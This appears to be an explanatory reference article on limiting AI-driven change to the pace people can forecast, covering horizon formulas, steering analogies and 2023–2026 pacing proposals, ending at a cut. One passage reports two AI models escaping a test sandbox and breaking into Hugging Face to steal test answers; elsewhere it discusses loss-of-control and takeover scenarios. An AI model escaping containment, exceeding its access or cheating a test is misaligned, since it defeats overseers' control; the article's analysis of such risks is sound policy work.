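# Limiting the pace of AI-driven change to what humans can forecast

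## What the criterion says and the terms it needs

The forecasting-horizon criterion is a proposed safety rule that artificial intelligence (AI) should change the world no faster than people can foresee the consequences and act on them. "Change" means change in work, institutions, security or daily life, so the rule can apply even when no single AI system is dangerous.

No law, government or AI company appears to use the criterion by name. Looser versions are common, and by late 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies had proposed some. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a "speed limit" on AI development. As Landymore describes them, neither proposal bases the limit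 on what people can forecast.

### The inequality

The criterion compares two lengths of time. The forecasting horizon, *H*, is the longest time ahead at which forecasts of a given kind still beat a stated baseline, meaning a simple rule such as "nothing will change". The steering lead time, *L*, is the time society needs to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. The criterion is then

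*H* ≥ *L*.

An imaginary city full of insurance offices needs three years to retrain its workers: six months to agree that a warning is credible, six months to approve the funding and two years to teach. Its economists can foresee job losses only one year ahead, so *H* is 1, *L* is 3, and the city falls short by two years. A claims handler who loses their job on the forecast date would need two more years to finish retraining. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, warns that faster AI progress could displace workers more quickly than they can retrain.

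The city could forecast better, or it could shorten the lead time by keeping a training programme staffed and funded in advance. If neither is enough, the criterion requires the change to slow down.

By how much? Speed does not appear in the inequality; it enters through *H*. Ecologists have a rough formula for this. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, apply it to systems in which small errors grow exponentially:

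*H* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Here δ is the error in what forecasters know about the present, Δ is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Better knowledge of the present lengthens the forecast horizon only a little, because δ is inside a logarithm. The growth rate matters far more, because if the same events happen twice as fast, λ doubles and the horizon halves.

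Suppose society behaved like that. Let *s* be the pace of change as a multiple of today's. The horizon becomes *H*/*s*, and the criterion becomes a speed limit of *s* ≤ *H*/*L*. For the city, that limit is one third of today's pace. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that slowing down only spreads the same events over more time. If forecasters fail because they cannot guess what someone will invent next, slower invention gives the city more time after each surprise but not much more warning before it.

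The lead time can also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, finds it plausible that faster transitions have higher costs. Its example is the labor market, where some economists draw the same lesson from the "China Shock", the rapid loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. If higher costs also mean longer queues for retraining, an acceleration would both shorten *H* and lengthen *L*.

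The closest published version of this inequality is in Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). They compare the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. If the interval is shorter, they call the result control lag. Their comparison doesn't include foresight, so it can give a different result from the criterion. If important updates arrive every six months and a response takes a year, there is a lag, but the criterion would still hold if everyone knew the content of each update two years beforehand. One wholly unforeseen change in a decade produces no lag but fails the criterion. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that a lag does not prove that safeguards fail, and the same is true of failing the criterion, since existing restrictions may already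 cover the change and a developer can postpone deployment.

### Capability, deployment and social change

AI-driven change to work and institutions happens after companies make models more capable and employers and governments start using them. A regulator could try to limit the speed of any of these three steps, but a limit on one does not limit the others.

AI capability can jump without changing anything outside the laboratory if the company keeps the new model to itself. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, an improved model does not automatically gain broader permissions or more influence in the world. Change can also continue without new capability. If every company stopped training models tomorrow, employers would keep installing existing ones and reorganising offices around them, probably for years. Even a cap on deployment would not tightly limit social change, because a count of licences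 does not distinguish between a thousand that clerks use to check their spelling and a thousand that replace the clerks.

Existing proposals mostly aim at the earlier links. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, distinguishes rules on the use of AI from rules on AI research. It suggests that capping the rate of progress may ease the pressure on societies to adapt. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who caps how far a technology may scale up in each period, through development or deployment, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

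The forecasting-horizon criterion is about social change, which is harder to limit directly than capability or deployment, because a government can order a company to hold back a model but cannot order a labor market to change by 2% a year. A working version of the criterion would therefore have to limit capability or deployment, and it would need a forecast of how strongly those drive social change.

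### Foreseeing and steering

Foreseeing a problem and being able to correct it are separate abilities. Meteorologists can track a hurricane for days, but nobody can change its path. Carmakers sometimes recall cars to fix faults that no engineer had foreseen. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 page by a research group that studies the future of AI, lists foreseeing problems separately from noticing them, responding before they grow and adjusting course.

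Steering has bottlenecks that better forecasts do not remove. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the American rollout of COVID vaccines, which the Food and Drug Administration's slow schedules reportedly delayed despite efforts to speed them up. A lack of foresight was hardly the cause of that delay. The paper predicts that human brains and institutional schedules will still limit how fast people can make good decisions, even with help from superintelligent AI advisers.

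Correction after the fact can work, but the criterion still requires foresight because some changes become hard to reverse while people wait to see their effects. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes this as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to intervene but hard to forecast the social effects. By the time the effects are plain, a remedy is too expensive and institutions have adapted to the technology. A car recall works because the cars can be returned, but a profession that has stopped training its juniors is much harder to restore.

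So the criterion matters most where change is hard to reverse, and a sensible version might exempt many reversible changes. For those, the shortfall, *L* minus *H*, only measures how long people live with a problem before help arrives, and some problems are worth tolerating for a while. A rule that required a reliable forecast before every step, even a small trial, would also prevent some of the experience that reliable forecasts depend on. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish what people learn about a technology as time passes from what they learn only by scaling it up.

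### How to score a forecast

Defining the forecasting horizon requires a measure of how good a forecast is. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens, (0.9 − 1)², and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

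Squaring the errors penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. A forecaster who says 90% on a long run of questions, when the events happen 70% of the time, gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would have given a better score of 0.21. This forecaster is poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. Good calibration alone is not worth much, however, since a person can be perfectly calibrated without providing any information by giving 50% for heads on every coin toss.

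This is why a score needs to be compared with that of a baseline forecast. A score of 0.21 is good compared with always saying 50%. But if past records already put the frequency of such events at 70%, anyone could have copied that number and scored the same, so the forecaster has added nothing. Similarly, if mass layoffs strike a city in one year out of twenty, a person who says 5% every January will average just under 0.05, which looks excellent but requires no other knowledge of the city. Other common baselines are "no change" and the current trend continued. Because AI advances so steadily, the trend can be much harder to beat than "no change", and the same set of forecasts may have a long horizon against one and a short horizon against the other.

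To find the horizon from scores, one sorts forecasts by how far ahead people made them and looks for the point where they stop beating the baseline. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav's study of two public forecasting websites, illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. They score 0.01 and 0.09 on whether it will rain tomorrow, and 0.36 and 0.90 on the average temperature a week ahead. Guessing would score 0.25, so their horizon would fall between a day and a week, though two questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

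niplav places the horizon where forecasts become no better than chance. Petchey and colleagues place it where forecasts stop being useful, and leave the user to decide how good "useful" is. For the criterion the second definition may be the more honest one, because a city council will not spend millions on a forecast that barely beats a coin. Petchey and colleagues also stress that horizons move. Weather forecasts reach further ahead than they did some decades ago, thanks to more computing power and better methods.

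Some people forecast much better than others. A superforecaster is a person with a top record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community and gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters. Many of them stayed near the top the following year, which suggests skill more than luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a 15% to 30% advantage for teams of superforecasters over prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and interprets this as a lower Brier score. The criterion doesn't specify whose forecasting horizon should count. A superforecaster may see a change coming two years before the officials who would have to act on it, and those officials may ignore the forecast.

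### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies' own safety rules are mostly based on dangerous capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold is the level of capability beyond which a system poses too much risk without further safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as in American aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The paper argues that risk thresholds are more principled but much harder to evaluate for AI. It recommends that companies use them to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

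*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls capability thresholds the most common approach in company frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one such framework 0% on the criterion of stating risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how a capability rule works. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, the company had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it was also dealing with a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical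 capabilities* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. This was pacing, meaning deliberately slowing development without stopping it, but OpenAI did it because of one model's abilities and the security incident, not because of forecasts of social change.

The criterion and capability thresholds can give opposite answers. An AI office assistant that can't help with hacking or weapons crosses no capability threshold, but if half the insurers in the imaginary city install it within a year, the city fails the criterion. If a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon arrives on the date forecasters gave five years earlier, the criterion might be satisfied, but a capability threshold would still rightly hold the model back. The criterion is therefore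 at best an addition to capability thresholds.

One company rule that refers to pace is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It has a threshold for AI that automates research, and one way to reach it is for the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. At the doubled rate, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a usual year multiplies effective scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. Reaching the threshold calls for stronger security, monitoring and alignment checks (tests of whether a model behaves as intended), but doesn't automatically require a slowdown. Because this part of the threshold compares AI progress with its own earlier rate, progress that never doubles in rate won't meet it, even if the earlier rate was already too fast for a city that needs three years.

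A risk threshold for catastrophe also depends on forecasts, but of an event that has never happened, so no one can build a track record of forecasting it. The criterion can draw on forecasts of layoffs, software adoption or hospital staffing, which prove right or wrong within months or years. The first main objection is that even with scores from such forecasts, nobody can measure society's forecasting horizon well enough to base a rule on it. The second is that the criterion would block beneficial progress. *From AGI to ASI* reports the argument that capping the rate of AI progress could delay advances in medicine, climate science and economic productivity.

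## The argument that change can outrun control

AI Impacts uses the example of a car to explain why speed alone can be dangerous. A car keeps moving while the driver reacts as well as while the brakes work, so even perfect brakes are useless to a driver who has no time to press them. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, who wrote the page, present an argument that AI could threaten human survival. The forecasting-horizon criterion depends only on a weaker conclusion, that above some speed people can no longer control the change.

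### The four premises

The argument goes as follows:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change weakens human control, because people need time to choose better than at random.
3. Change could become so fast that people have almost no part in it.
4. A future that people have no continuing part in choosing will probably be bad by human standards.

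"Rapid change" can refer to several things. AI Impacts distinguishes how fast AI systems act, how fast new ones appear, how fast AI produces other technologies such as weapons, and how fast society changes as a result. The criterion is about the last of these.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues in detail that AI could drive rapid technological change. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running it about 10-fold. If those trends last until AI contributes as much research as people do, AI's contribution would then grow about 25-fold a year. These figures measure research effort, and the paper predicts uneven results, with faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.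 AI Impacts lists the objection that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies do. AI's advances since 2024 have largely answered that objection for mathematics and programming, but they are weak evidence about hospitals or courts.

Speed weakens control only when events accelerate more than people's responses do. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* compares accelerating AI-driven change to Tetris, in which blocks fall faster and faster until the player's moves become so poor that the game ends. A Tetris player's reactions hardly improve during a game, but the same list includes the counterargument that AI will probably raise the pace at which people can take part in events.

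The idea that change could outpace people altogether long predates today's AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that machines more intelligent than people would bring a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable.

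Vinge attributed both the wall and the extreme speed of change to superhuman intelligence. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. Slowing down helps people forecast if events are coming too fast for them, but not if the events are beyond their understanding. A dog cannot forecast its owner's career, even if the owner changes jobs only once a decade. If Vinge was right, a slower pace would postpone the wall without helping people predict what lies beyond it. They might still be able to forecast results much further ahead than the steps leading to them, just as a chess novice can predict who will win a grandmaster's game but not the grandmaster's moves.

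The weakest premise is that a future without human steering would be bad. AI Impacts lists the objection that deliberate steering may have played little part in civilization's survival. The criterion can rest on the more modest claim that steering prevents a good share of ordinary harm, such as clerks losing their jobs before a city has retrained them.

A harder objection to the criterion, also on the AI Impacts page, is that the argument applies to a wide range of technologies. The historian of science David Collingridge illustrated his dilemma of control with the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example, in which people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used but could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in gasoline. The car would surely have failed the criterion, yet civilization survived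 it, so the criterion's defenders need to explain why AI would be worse. One answer is that the damage from cars built up over decades, which gave governments time to react to harms that nobody had forecast.

### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show what less time would mean, in which every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

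If everything sped up tenfold, including thought and conversation, history would take the same course, only faster. The paper notes this and offers a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They have a tenth of the time to think about the same inventions. The paper claims that human decisions would struggle to keep up, not that accelerated progress would be worse overall than the usual kind. The thought experiment supports that claim only to the extent that people and institutions stay slow.

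Agreements between rivals are vulnerable to the same mismatch. Two rivals who could each gain by cheating may still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again under the same rules, because cheating now would cost them the other side's trust later. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each year, mutual cooperation pays each side 3, mutual cheating pays each side 1, and a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5. If a cheated partner never cooperates again, honesty pays as long as the chance that the rules survive until next year is at least

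(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 50%.

If the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving each yearly round, it is stable. If upheavals come ten times as fast, that chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and each side does better by cheating. Holding ten rounds a year would bring the chance per round back to 90%, but governments that need years to negotiate a treaty cannot easily do that. Familiar kinds of change, such as cheaper shipping, do less damage because the partners can still tell whether the agreement is worth keeping.

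### Driving in fog

Many traffic codes include a rule that drivers should go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The criterion is the same rule with time in place of distance. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car needs about 82 metres to stop from 90 km/h and about 35 metres from 50 km/h. A driver who can see 40 metres through fog can therefore stop within that distance at 50 km/h but not at 90 km/h.

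The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the fog around AI is much thicker than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) describes a driver doing 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is and barely able to see an outstretched hand. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to braking to about 50 km/h, but after Amodei published more specific proposals, he decided 85 km/h would have been fairer. He considers both speeds unacceptable and thinks the driver has to stop. The criterion gives nearly the same result, because with one metre of visibility the driver in the calculation above could go at little more than 2 km/h.

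Another reason to stop rather than slow down is that a slower car still reaches the same cliff edge, only later. Häggström calculates the delay from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. If the point of no return is six model generations away, and he suspects it is closer, the waits add up to 84 days. That time helps only if people use it to locate the point of no return or to build safeguards against passing it.

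The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses almost the same picture in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025), with everyone in one car on a foggy mountain road, but he recommends headlights and guardrails. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead of pursuing goals, and that blocks another AI system's action if the estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. In terms of the criterion, headlights lengthen *H* and guardrails limit the damage when *H* is too short. Bengio's plan doesn't depend on persuading the driver to brake, as Häggström's does, but the headlights have to work before the car reaches the dangerous bend.

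Both analogies assume that disaster lies ahead, which people less worried about AI dispute. AI Impacts includes their objection that anyone who predicts something as rare as the destruction of humanity should carry a high burden of proof. Our inability to forecast AI's effects does not settle the dispute, since it also keeps us from knowing that those effects will be safe.

### When slowing down lengthens the horizon

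A driver in fog can see a fixed distance ahead, so driving more slowly gives more seconds of warning. It is less clear that slowing AI-driven change would give forecasters more warning in the same way. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters.

Suppose forecasts stay useful for four doublings of AI capability, and society needs 24 months to respond to a problem. If capability doubles every 7 months, forecasts stay useful for 28 months, which leaves enough time to respond. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they stay useful for only 14.4 months, 9.6 months less than society needs. Over 24 months, capability grows about 11-fold at the slower rate and about 100-fold at the faster one. On these assumptions, the criterion would allow at most one doubling every six months. The four doublings and the 24 months are invented, but the doubling times match estimates from 2025 and 2026 by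 the AI evaluator METR for its task time horizon.

The result no longer holds if forecast error grows with calendar time. Elections, recessions and wars can ruin a forecast whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If such events limit useful forecasts to 28 months at any pace of AI progress, the response fits within the forecast period at both speeds. If the limit is 18 months, the response takes too long at either speed, and no slowdown would help.

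In practice, both sources of error probably matter. If errors grow exponentially, as in the ecologists' formula, the two growth rates add up and the horizons combine as

1/*H* = 1/*H*₁ + 1/*H*₂,

where *H*₁ is the horizon that calendar time alone would allow and *H*₂ the horizon that doublings alone would allow. The last row of the table assumes that calendar time alone would allow 60 months.

| What limits the forecast | Horizon with 7-month doublings | Horizon with 3.6-month doublings | Does a 24-month response fit? |
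|---|---|---|---|
| Four doublings | 28 months | 14.4 months | Only with 7-month doublings |
| Calendar time, 28 months | 28 months | 28 months | At both speeds |
| Calendar time, 18 months | 18 months | 18 months | At neither speed |
| Four doublings and calendar time, 60 months | 19.1 months | 11.6 months | At neither speed |

In the mixed case, the response would fit only if capability doubled no faster than every 10 months. The argument for slowing down therefore depends on AI progress causing much of the error in people's forecasts. It also depends on capability driving social change fairly directly, though some researchers think society slows AI's effects on its own.

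### Steering by feedback

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, and this works equally well whether the disturbance is a cold front, an open window or a crowd of guests. If people could control AI's effects in the same way, how far ahead they can forecast would hardly matter, and limiting the pace of change to what they can forecast would be the wrong requirement.

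Collingridge's own answer to his dilemma was close to this. He thought that predicting a technology's consequences early on was hopeless, so people should make decisions that are easy to correct. Croy quotes his definition of such decisions as ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where its costs are small and easy to eliminate. Genus and Stirling add in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he preferred many small units to a few large ones and wanted society to avoid decisions that it cannot make in small steps. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and associated inflexibility with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI is a mixed case by those standards, because a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot update in an afternoon, but a data center is a large, expensive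 and specialised investment.

Feedback works even on problems that nobody imagined beforehand, and the history of the car suggests that societies rely on it heavily. But the faster a problem grows, the worse it gets before feedback can correct it. Suppose software in the imaginary city of insurers wrongly rejects 1% of claims, and the error rate doubles every year. A regulator who takes three years to notice and fix the problem will stop it at 8%. If the rate doubles every six months, the same regulator will stop it at 64%.

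Reacting more forcefully is a poor substitute for reacting sooner. People who use a shower with a slow boiler learn this when they turn the tap too far, wait, and then scald themselves. In a simple mathematical model, a controller makes corrections in proportion to the error it measured some time ago:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *x* is the error, *k* is the strength of the correction and *τ* is the delay. Once *k* × *τ* exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), each correction overshoots by more than the last. An institution with a long delay therefore has to correct gently, and gentle corrections work only on problems that grow slowly. This is a reason to limit the speed of change even without any forecasting, but the limit depends on how long people take to notice and respond.

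Feedback also needs some foresight, because a thermostat's designer has to know to measure temperature. Croy objects that in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, since nobody knew cars would cause any. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and choosing how much to spend requires a rough idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A less flexible approach may be more reasonable if the mistakes are trivial or the need is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car had been in 1908. He recommends keeping some easily corrected options under development, without requiring every option to be easy to correct.

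Small trials provide only some of that foresight. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it more widely and embed it in economic and social life. For example, a trial in one insurance office cannot show what happens to a city's labor market when every office installs the same software.

AI could make feedback much faster. AI Impacts lists this among its counterarguments, because technology that brings new risks sooner can also help people detect and respond to them sooner. Software that spots a wave of wrongful rejections within an hour might help claimants more than a good forecast made a year earlier. But if the corrections also happen within the hour, officials may end up approving them without understanding them. The claims system would then be under control, but people would have less and less part in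 controlling it, which is the loss the AI Impacts argument warns about.

### When nobody can undo the harm

Feedback can correct a mistake only if people survive it and the damage can be undone. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi whose driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Because the crash would kill them, the family could not use it to make a better choice next time.

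Small steps limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, but they offer much less protection against irreversible ones. If the taxi jumps the bridge once a week for a year, with a 1% chance of a fatal crash each time, the chance that it crashes is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Spreading the same 52 jumps over ten years doesn't change that. A slower pace reduces the risk of irreversible harm only if people use the extra time to make each step safer or to skip some steps. If they can do neither, Häggström's advice to stop the car follows naturally.

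Feedback can therefore replace the criterion when people can easily undo a change. It can't when the harm is irreversible, because the warning has to come at least one steering lead time before the event. The criterion may even be too weak for irreversible harm, since a forecast can beat a baseline and still be far too unreliable to justify risking such harm.

Deciding which changes are irreversible is also a forecast, though often an easier one. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies, and it can know this without predicting what anyone will do with them. Genus and Stirling similarly argue that the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes may concern a whole class of similar decisions, even when they know little about the particular technology. Gradual changes are harder to classify. An insurer that hands its claims to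 AI can rehire its staff a month later, but after fifteen years there may be nobody left who knows the work. A regulator would have to guess when during that time the change became permanent.

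## Proposals to pace AI and what sets the speed in each

Most of the main proposals to pace AI would slow the training of new models or their use in AI research. They set the permitted speed by a number of days, a share of computing power or a judgment about safety, and forecasts of social change play little part. None would have a regulator limit AI-driven change to a pace humans can forecast, though some of the earliest ideas came closer to this than most later ones.

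### The 2023 proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. None of the leading laboratories paused. The signers said that even the developers could not understand, predict or reliably control their systems, and that more powerful ones should be built only once people were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Like the criterion, this condition depends on a forecast, but the letter contained no test for such confidence.

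Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection applies to safety research, but a government could have used extra time in 2023 to retrain workers or write laws.

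Two months after the letter, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI capability, backed by a new international organization. They wanted to keep AI safe and smooth its integration into society, which is close to the purpose of the criterion. They did not name a rate, and a limit such as 20% a year would mean little without an agreed way to measure capability.

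The proposal closest to the criterion appeared on an online forum the same year. It rests on the claim that society has an "adaptive limit", the fastest rate at which the economy can adjust to new technology, and that AI had already exceeded it. Students spend three to six years at university, employees keep a job for five to ten, and prices and contracts change slowly. By this reasoning, an economy would need five to ten years to absorb a product like ChatGPT, but OpenAI released GPT-4 within four months of it. The early release therefore added disruption but almost no benefit, because the benefits depend on how fast firms reorganise. The proposed remedy was to limit growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is about 58%, or a doubling every 18 months. This would have postponed GPT-4 from March 2023 to March 2029.

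The adjustment time doesn't fully justify the speed limit. Growth of 58% a year multiplies computing power by about 10 over five years and 100 over ten, so the limit is right only if society can absorb about that much in one adjustment period. Critics also pointed out that adjustment periods can overlap. An insurer that ignored the first ChatGPT can adopt its successor directly, much as some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones.

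In the criterion's notation, the adaptive limit involves *L* but not *H*. Foresight would still matter under this limit. If students had known in 2018 what GPT-4 could do, some would have chosen other degrees, and the economy would have had less left to adjust when the model arrived.

### A request for brakes

Interest in slowing AI revived in July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they left for later what the speed limit would be, who would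 set it and how it would be checked.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the letter's full text. Part of the letter's reasoning, like the criterion, starts from the difficulty of forecasting. The signers write that it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate AI progress, and that capabilities could grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them, so society may need more time. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signers, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

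The companies wanted the government involved because each expected to lose by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the same problem that undermines agreements between rivals. Altman said that AI development might have to slow to give society enough time to "harden" against new capabilities. The time needed for this is part of the steering lead time, but Altman did not say how long hardening would take or who would decide that it was complete.

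Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, thought the statement too soft because its signers wrote only that a good outcome from AI "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could still sign. The vagueness also hid a practical gap. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, another post by Mowshowitz, a commenter who supports pacing admits to having no idea how to measure the speed limit.

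Some follow-up work addresses that gap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay went further than the employees' statement by calling for an immediate slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. His second was a fear that this recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

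His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. According to Nolan, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the damage was small. Amodei worried that stronger models could do the same, and thought that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

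He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
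3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. The pace would depend on how long companies need to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had taken that time. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and to devote it mostly to alignment research. He added that slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use the technology.

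Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. However, the essay's second step did not yet include a number for that pace.

### The waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would owe a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, not just when they sell one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

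The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished training a model on 1 March and the wait were 90 days, its engineers could not use that model to design or train a successor until 30 May. Until then, they could continue their research with the previous model.

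Amodei chose a waiting period because he saw no clear line between ordinary automation and the kind he fears. AI companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations, but a model might someday build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and that successor might do the same. A delay between generations applies to the whole range, so nobody has to decide exactly where the danger begins, though an agency would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

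The final principle would instead tie the pace of AI to progress in safety research, whether or not anyone could foresee what the models would do to society. As Parekh (2026) summarises it in *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that cross them without matching gains in safety and security. The company would have to wait for those gains, which could take two months or five years.

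Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of these rules. Its 14-day wait covers only research on more capable AI, and Parekh notes that safety and security staff may use the new model during the wait. To better protect its next model's weights and improve the model's alignment, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei calls the steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

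### Pause first, then negotiate

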